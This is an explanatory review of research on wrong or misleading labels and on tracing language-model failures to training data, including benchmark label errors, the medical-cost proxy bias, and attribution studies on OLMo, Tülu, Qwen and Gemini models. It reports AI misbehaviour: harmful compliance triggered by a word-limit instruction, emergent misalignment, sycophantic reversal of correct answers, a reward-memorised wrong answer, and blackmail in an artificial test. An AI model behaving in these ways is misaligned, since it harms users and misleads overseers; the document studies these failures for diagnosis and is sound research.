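Test sets built from model failures collect wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a model repeatedly failed to classify, and Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label. ImageNet-A was also built from images that models misclassified, but its label error rate was about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. People were asked to select clear images of single objects for it, which probably kept the rate down.

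Wrong test labels can also hide failures. *RePOPE* (2025) reports on relabelling a benchmark that asks models whether an object appears in a picture. With the new labels, the number of objects wrongly reported as present almost doubled for most models on one part of the benchmark. The old labels contained the same mistakes, so the additional errors had counted as correct answers.

Language model benchmarks also contain wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the recorded answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong recorded answer, according to a language model that weighed the judgements of several others. Some errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks had copied, so correcting one benchmark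 leaves the same errors in others.

Land and Bikel also found a reward model, a model trained to score answers, that agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This may be because its training data, 40 million preference pairs, overlapped with the benchmarks. If so, the model had learned the errors, and its agreement would have made the wrong labels look correct.

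*Jais 3* (2026), a paper about an Arabic language model, describes the same limitation in its benchmark review, which misses faulty questions that all the models answer as recorded. The developers reviewed every question that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a benchmark about culture to 18.2% in a medical one.

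### Medical cost as a label for medical need

A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used program that predicted each patient's future medical costs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

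The developers had used cost as a stand-in for need. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment and so have higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The model learned this difference correctly. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it predicted costs equally well for both groups.

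Confident learning would help little here, because the recorded costs were not clerical errors and the model's predictions fit them. Trusted items would not help either if an expert verified only the costs. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with a different measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Even then, ranking suspicious patients would not fix it, because the whole label column needs to be replaced with a better measure of need.

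*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. It also notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

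## Tracing unwanted behaviour of language models to post-training data

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses far less data but determines much of how the model answers. The post-training data is therefore a sensible place to look first when an assistant develops an odd or harmful behaviour.

### Wrong labels in post-training

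Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to make example responses to prompts more probable. The responses serve as labels, so a mislabelled example is one whose response the model shouldn't imitate. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studied these cases with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some SFT examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

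Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, gives each pair a score:

score = β × (rise in log-probability of the accepted response − rise in log-probability of the rejected response)

Both rises are relative to the model before preference training, and β is a constant. DPO applies the logistic regression loss to this score, so swapping the two responses has the same effect as changing a label from +1 to −1. A pair is mislabelled if the rejected response is the better one.

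In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) explains that training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. If β is 0.05 and responses with some odd trait get 0.1 more reward than others, their odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

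In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a wrong label is a reward that is too high or too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but for which training mistakenly gave a higher reward to 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 in its reasoning, but still gave 48 as its final answer. Internal activity linked to 48 was already present as the model read the problem statement, which suggests that it had memorised that answer.

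### Harmful requests with a word limit

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, compares the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model just before and just after preference training. This was possible because the OLMo 2 family of open language models was released with its training data and with copies of the models saved between training stages.

Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the prompt added "(no more than 50 words)". Xiao and Aranguri found a similar change across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real chatbot conversations. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test of attribution than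 most.

Their method uses activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes for each piece of text. It has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. Run both responses through the earlier model and average one layer's activations over each response. Subtract the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful response.
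2. Repeat this for 150 prompts and average the differences. The result is a behaviour vector that represents the change from refusing to complying.
3. For each preference pair in the training data, subtract the average activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one, again using the earlier model.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the behaviour vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

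With only two activations, the behaviour vector might be (3, 1). A preference pair with the vector (2, 1) would have a similarity of 7/(√10 × √5) = 0.99 and rank near the top. Swapping its responses would change its vector to (−2, −1) and its similarity to −0.99. A pair with the vector (−1, 3), perhaps one that favours longer answers, would have a similarity of 0.

In the real data, the similarities ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. The highest-ranked pairs were requests for crude, sexual or insulting material, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were similar requests where the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

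As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added the behaviour vector to the earlier model's activations. This made the model comply with harmful requests much more often, but only when they came with a formatting instruction. They then changed the training data and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
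| Swap the responses in those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, and slightly worse results in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

As with Alice's cars, correcting labels worked better than deleting examples, probably because a swapped pair pushes the model towards refusal, while a removed pair has no effect.

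Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs. The highest-ranked pairs do look mislabelled, but the retraining result alone is weak evidence that the thousands of others are, because swapping a correctly labelled pair can also make a model refuse more.

The way the labels were produced could plausibly have led to mistakes. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The answer with the highest grade became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave more credit for following instructions than for avoiding harm, a harmful answer that met a word limit could get a higher grade than a refusal.

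Xiao and Aranguri chose which source models to drop by finding those whose accepted responses appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Four versions of the ranking produced four different sets of models. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include a response from at least one of the four, whereas the other two experiments involved 8% of pairs. The 84% reduction is therefore not directly comparable with the reductions in those experiments.

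### Comparing activations with gradients and a judge

Xiao and Aranguri compared their activation-based ranking with two others. One used a language model judge to rank pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The other adapted LESS, an existing method that compares compressed gradients, to preference pairs. The activation-based ranking worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both of the others did better when they removed the smallest number.

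Ranking all the pairs with activations took 12 GPU-hours, or about $30, and ranking them with gradients took 128 GPU-hours, or about $320. The judge cost $500. However, the $30 doesn't include the cost of building the behaviour vector. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and collected 100 responses to each from both models, with and without a formatting instruction. A language model then scored all 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge scored in the training data. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

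All these rankings require someone to have noticed the behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unwanted changes by comparing random chatbot prompts with random preference pairs and grouping those with similar vectors. Some groups showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, and others showed changes in formatting and wordier greetings. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

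### Which bad advice matters most

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) investigates whether some training examples contribute more to this effect than others.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice on cars and education. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects ranging from household emergencies to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were aligned. After fine-tuning on the career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

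To trace a model's tendency to give misaligned answers, Paulo and colleagues needed a gradient that represented many answers at once. They computed the gradient for each answer and weighted it by how far the answer's score was from the average for the same question. This gave aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs, which cancelled out features they shared, such as being in English. They used the result with EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on misalignment.

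For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. They removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting parameters and data order:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| 20% with most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with least influence | almost 55% |
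| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

In the fourth row, deleting the least influential bad advice made the model worse, probably because that advice was relatively mild and removing it left a more extreme dataset. One such example recommended an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. By contrast, one of the most influential examples told a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best.

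Training on small parts of the data supports this explanation. A model trained on only the most influential tenth gave misaligned answers about 20 percentage points more often than one trained on a random tenth, and a model trained on the least influential tenth gave them about 20 points less often. Even the model trained on the least influential tenth was still misaligned, though.

Paulo and colleagues couldn't fully explain what made an example influential. Influential examples tended to give advice that was more clearly wrong and more confident, but ranking examples by these qualities worked less well than ranking them by influence. Neither the length of an example nor the model's loss on it was much use. Influential examples may matter partly because they teach the narrow task more strongly. Models trained on only the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice on the original subject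 slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

### A better detector can be a worse filter

In another experiment, half of the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC gave a slightly less misaligned model than removing the 20% ranked highest by WildGuard.

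Out of every 100 examples, 50 were bad and each method removed 20. All 20 that WildGuard removed were bad, compared with about 19 of EK-FAC's 20, so about 30 bad examples remained either way. With that many left, it mattered more which bad examples a method removed than whether it removed 19 or 20, and EK-FAC removed more influential ones.

The result depends on how much data the developer is willing to remove. If Paulo and colleagues had removed half the dataset, choosing the examples with WildGuard would have eliminated nearly all the bad advice, while choosing them with EK-FAC would have left more of it. A good detector is therefore the natural choice when the developer can remove everything it flags. Influence estimates are more useful when the developer can remove less data, or when all the examples are bad.

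Paulo and colleagues tested whether developers could compute influence once on a small model and reuse the scores for others. They fine-tuned ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families on the bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, but on career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

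Retraining gave more encouraging results. Scores from another model usually still helped to choose which examples to remove, though generally less than the model's own scores. Scores didn't clearly transfer better within a model family than between families, so a smaller version of the same model is not necessarily a good substitute.

### Starting from a concept instead of an output

An influence function that starts from a single failing output can select training examples because of incidental words in that output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that recommended violence when asked about revenge. Its answer also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech, and the influence function selected training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

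Kowal and colleagues trace a trait, such as "evil", rather than a failing output. They represent the trait with a concept vector v, a direction in the model's activations. In the influence formula, they replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of v · a, where a is the activations on the test input. An example's score then estimates how training on it changes the strength of the trait. For the revenge question, the method pointed to training examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, almost all from the misaligned part of the data.

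They also show that two faster methods approximate this one. Dropping the inverse Hessian and the terms that connect activations to parameters leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. That gradient roughly reflects the difference between the training response and what the model would have written itself. Replacing the gradient with this difference gives the first method, projection difference. Dropping the model's own response too gives the second, the vector filter.

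| Method | Score of a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | test gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | gradient of v · a × inverse Hessian × training gradient | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response) | 142 s |
| Vector filter | v · activations for the training response | 57 s |

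The times for the first two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. The vector filter's weakness is that it gives a high score to any response with the trait, even if the model would already have written something similar and has little to learn from it. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking closely resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected response instead of the model's own.

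Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half ordinary and half misaligned. Concept Influence was best at choosing which examples to remove. The two faster methods did better than influence functions when the bad data was openly harmful, such as bad medical advice or extreme opinions. They were much less reliable when the bad data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

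In a summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data looks very different from the failure, and activations when the two are similar. This is consistent with the OLMo 2 case, where the suspect pairs closely resembled the failure, and with the vector filter's success on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by people. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

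These successes may not extend to most behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no attribution method it tested on OLMo 3 beat random filtering for most behaviours.

High scores for finding planted data can also be misleading. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks training examples by combining the activations at the end of a prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the response. In a dataset with planted harmful examples, 99.6% of this method's top 100 were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS. But the other examples were ordinary harmless instructions, so the test mainly measured how well each method detects harmful examples. The bad-advice experiments showed that the best detector doesn't always identify the most influential examples.

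### Screening data before training

Projection difference and the vector filter need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so developers can use them to screen data in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this use of persona vectors, which represent character traits as differences between average activations. It notes that such screening can catch examples missed by filters that rely on a language model's judgement.

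Bhalla and colleagues screen preference data without first choosing a trait to look for. They break activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and test which features occur significantly more often in accepted or rejected responses. A developer can then decide which of these differences the model should learn. In a case study, they found that training on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made a model easier to trick into harmful answers.

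Unwanted traits can also be suppressed without removing examples. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence by rewriting the responses to 5% of prompts, then tried four ways of suppressing them. One was to add an instruction to show the trait during training and leave it out afterwards, so that the model could learn the trait as a response to the instruction rather than as a general habit. The others were adding the trait's vector to the activations during training, subtracting a trait score from the reward, and filtering out the words that expressed the trait. All four could substantially reduce the traits, but filtering words was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response.

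### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used no influence scores. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. Staff looked into its verbal habits and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. Most were harmless metaphors, so the increase didn't seem urgent, but the numbers rose further with GPT-5.4.

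The first clue came from comparing users by the personality they had chosen for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its average response contained almost 80 times as many mentions as the average response under other settings. This comparison works much like statistical debugging. If each mention counts as a failing run, Tarantula's formula gives the Nerdy setting a score of about 0.667/(0.667 + 0.025), or 0.96.

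OpenAI suspected the training because mentions had grown from one model to the next, although the setting's prompt, which asked for playful language, could also have explained the difference. Its coding agent, Codex, compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the responses with these words. Because the responses compared were to the same task, this preference cannot be due to some tasks calling for more goblins.

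That still didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in other personalities, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

Reinforcement learning made creature metaphors more common, and some of the resulting responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI thinks that training on these examples then reinforced the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also led to the discovery of similar mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

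Reusing a model's responses as training data makes the original error harder to find, because the effects of a biased reward then appear in ordinary example responses. Searching only the fine-tuning data would have revealed the examples that mention goblins, but not the reward that favoured them. Deleting those examples would have helped for a while, but the reward could have produced more.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex.

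The investigation didn't need influence scores because the habit involved specific words and OpenAI had recorded the personality and reward for each response. There is strong evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but the evidence that reusing outputs in training did so is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't describe training a model with the same reward but without the reused outputs.

### When there is no word to search for

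Many unwanted habits don't involve a particular word that one could search for in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that searches descriptions of the training examples instead, and tests it on Tülu 3, an open model with about 940,000 SFT examples. A language model first wrote ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". For a failing response, the tool picks the descriptions that best capture the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data. It then identifies which features of the failing prompt are most common in the prompts of those examples.

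Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with code when the questions contained formal words. The tool found formal, elaborate vocabulary in the prompts of 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. The comparison between datasets matters because a high count alone could mean that a feature is common everywhere.

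Tülu 3 also denied true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. Murray and colleagues traced this to about 250 training examples that corrected false premises in questions of the same form, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. When they trained models with fewer of these examples, the models denied fewer true facts. Adding questions with true premises and correct answers also reduced these denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. A search for wrong labels would have missed the examples that caused the problem, because their labels were all correct.

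## Failures that no small set of examples causes

Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's denials to about 250 examples, but other habits persist even after developers remove the examples that seem most likely to cause them.

### Filtering seven habits out of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, describe such habits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They started with the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the data OLMo's developers used. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter.

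They picked seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal on politics, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples with four kinds of method:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the behaviour.
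- An activation-based method, adapted from Xiao and Aranguri's, compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the example with how it had shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A probe, which is a small classifier, scored the model's activations on each example. Its training data consisted of responses that another model had written to show either the behaviour or its opposite.
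- A language model judge read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of each ranking, fine-tuned again from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%. Only refusal responded reliably to the removals. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but on all the other tests, too, that model behaved like the one before fine-tuning, so the training had probably gone badly.

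Only 50 of the 25,000 examples, or about 0.2%, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each filter removed at least 2,500 examples, enough to include all 50, yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training documents, the share of answers with bold type didn't fall either. This result is surprising enough to need replication.

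Most of the behaviours also appeared when the fine-tuning data consisted only of coding problems, or only of reasoning and science problems. Bold type and validating feelings were less prominent in these models, and refusals didn't increase at all. Refusals came back when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. They had also found that removing these examples weakened the behaviour.

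### A test with a known cause

The negative results could simply mean that the methods were faulty. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while the harmless conversations alone did not. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers |
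|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge, the probe and the activation-based method can therefore find the data behind a behaviour in at least one case, and removing that data reduces the behaviour. A simple bug in the scoring or retraining is thus unlikely to explain the failures on OLMo's habits. The control doesn't show that EK-FAC can find such data, though. EK-FAC differs from random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, and each percentage comes from at most 800 answers, so chance alone could produce a gap that large.

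EK-FAC removed more harmful examples than the activation-based method, but left about twice as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues had better results with EK-FAC on the same family of models. When they trained on successive tenths of their bad advice, misalignment generally fell steadily from the most influential tenth to the least. Their results may have been better because they traced the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers.

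The control was also much easier than the seven habits. Half of the data was harmful, and that half came from one source and could be recognised by a reader. A method can pass this test and still miss a cause spread faintly across thousands of ordinary examples.

Even openly bad data can be highly redundant. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad-advice examples, about 300, made the model roughly as misaligned as training on all 5,900. Deleting a few hundred examples from such a dataset leaves more than enough to cause the failure.

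### Habits learned before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. The model may have learned the behaviours during mid-training, as part of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Or fine-tuning may have taught the behaviours, with many examples each contributing a little.

Several findings suggest that the model learned these behaviours before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and included Tülu 3 data that its developers later reused for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A clear difference remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that coding data reproduced least.

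Rosser and Lee also repeated parts of the experiment on the model from before mid-training, which they had to train for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, and coding data alone reproduced less of the assistant-like behaviour. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had taught many of the habits. But filtering was still weak, so earlier learning is probably not the whole explanation. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because other tests suggested that fine-tuning taught it, but filtering the fine-tuning data of the mid-trained model didn't remove it.

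The reduced training limits the study's conclusions. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model, so some score differences may reflect whether the model stayed on task. The experiments also cover only one model family, and a model with less assistant-like data in its earlier training might respond better to filtering.

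Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for causes even earlier, in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they studied features in the activations of four open models, including a feature linked to requests for an "evil" assistant. Strengthening that feature in an otherwise well-behaved model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify something the models can already represent.

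Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated such features, to find where the features came from. Many were about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. So a document can closely resemble a failure without being enough to cause it. The models may still have learned the features from similar documents during pretraining, when they read them in a different context and among far more text. The experiment doesn't rule this out. The models' real pretraining data isn't public, so the web documents were a stand-in for it.

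### A habit spread across preference pairs

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from OLMo 3's preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then challenged the answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

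Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in the training data included a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the assistant giving in to a false correction. But in 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to a challenge.

Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes accepted responses from rejected ones, so it can make a model more like Qwen3-32B in ways that no single pair shows. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. They predicted each trained model's rate of giving in from

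ln(rate of the model that wrote the accepted responses / rate of the model that wrote the rejected responses).

This number accounted for about 76% of the variation. Swapping the two writers reverses its sign. OLMo 3 had a rate of 35% after training on the 125,000 pairs as they were, and 0.6% after training on them with the responses swapped.

Deleting pairs did much less. The activation-based method that had worked on harmful requests in OLMo 2 failed here, even when Blank and colleagues used it to remove 60,000 pairs. They found that 75,000 random pairs produced the full effect, so the developers could have left out over 70% of the data without weakening the effect. A random sample of that size would contain part of any small set of bad examples, so this finding alone doesn't prove that the cause is spread across the data. Together with the failed filtering and the lack of visible examples,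 it makes such a set an unlikely cause.

The cause is easier to describe as a choice in the pipeline than as a list of records. A developer could find it by changing which models write the responses, much as BugDoc changes one setting at a time. Swapping all the responses isn't a practical repair because it would also teach the model to prefer worse answers. Blank and colleagues suggest using models that are about equally likely to give in to write the responses. Their tests used only factual multiple-choice questions, and the models they trained had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for other forms of flattery and for larger models.

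Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar pattern in another model family. Researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before post-training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, varying the source of the responses. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. Both traits largely disappeared when the responses came from OLMo's own training data.

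The researchers then took the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date and replaced Gemini's responses with OLMo's. This removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when they replaced or deleted 540 prompts that led to role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that when developers delete the clearest examples, related behaviour in the remaining data still produces the failure.

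These prompts were only 5% to 7% of the data, so a small set of examples can control a behaviour even when deleting those examples has no effect. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model had written the responses, so the same explanation evidently doesn't fit every trait.

### Causes smaller than an example

A cause can also look spread across many examples because the ranking uses the wrong unit. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick up a preference from data that doesn't mention it, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They trained a teacher model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then named that animal more often when asked for its favourite.

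Weckbecker and colleagues tested the rankings by comparing students trained on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of the data. When they ranked whole sequences, the difference between the two students on OLMo 3 was close to zero for every method, except when the animal was a dog. Ranking single tokens worked better. With EK-FAC, the difference ranged from 25% to 130% of the full training effect, depending on the model and animal. If only a few tokens in each sequence carry the preference, averaging over the sequence hides most of the signal. Token rankings were still inconsistent, and they couldn't explain why the rankings worked for some combinations and not others.

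No small set of documents seems to cause toxic language either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced a small model's toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 without a comparable loss of fluency.

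### Examples that matter in combination

Most rankings score examples one at a time, and adding up the scores ignores how examples interact. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the usual sum:

change in test loss ≈ sum of the separate estimates + ½ × move × Hessian of the test loss × move.

Here "move" is the estimated change in the parameters when the whole group is removed. The correction has a term for every pair of examples. This term is typically positive if both examples push the model in a similar direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions. The corrected estimates ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than the plain sums did in tests on six combinations of dataset and model.

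But the correction covers only one source of interaction. In the fifteen-row example, let the test loss be half the squared difference between the new car's score and its correct label of −1. Removing all five mislabelled cars lowers this loss from 1.39 to 0.50. The plain sum predicts a loss of 1.02, and the corrected estimate is slightly worse, at 1.04. Most of the error comes from the estimated move, because the Hessian used to calculate it still includes the five cars.

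Developers can also learn only so much by inspecting data in isolation, because examples interact. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that examples with little effect in one training set can cause harmful behaviour when combined with other data that is harmless on its own.

### What attribution is useful for

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should help developers discover which properties make data useful, so they can apply what they learn to new data. They distinguish an example's past contribution from its future value. An example that helped a model learn a skill may add little once the model has it, while a text that was too advanced earlier may become useful. Developers therefore can't decide what to train on next just by listing the most influential past examples.

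They also separate five questions: which data contributed, what those data have in common, whether that pattern predicts new results, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shapes the model's internal computation. A single influence score isn't enough to answer all five. For example, a developer who improves a model by deleting some documents knows that the deletion helped, but could still be wrong about why those documents were harmful.

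Matlin and colleagues propose a demanding test of their own position. Developers would use attribution on one dataset to find a rule for selecting data, then apply the rule to a different dataset. The rule would have to outperform less compute-intensive methods, such as a text classifier, when total compute is equal, including the compute used to find the rule. They report no new experiments, so their position remains a proposal. Still, their distinction between past contribution and future value is convincing, and it also applies to debugging, because a developer traces the failure in a finished model but any repair has to work in the next training run.

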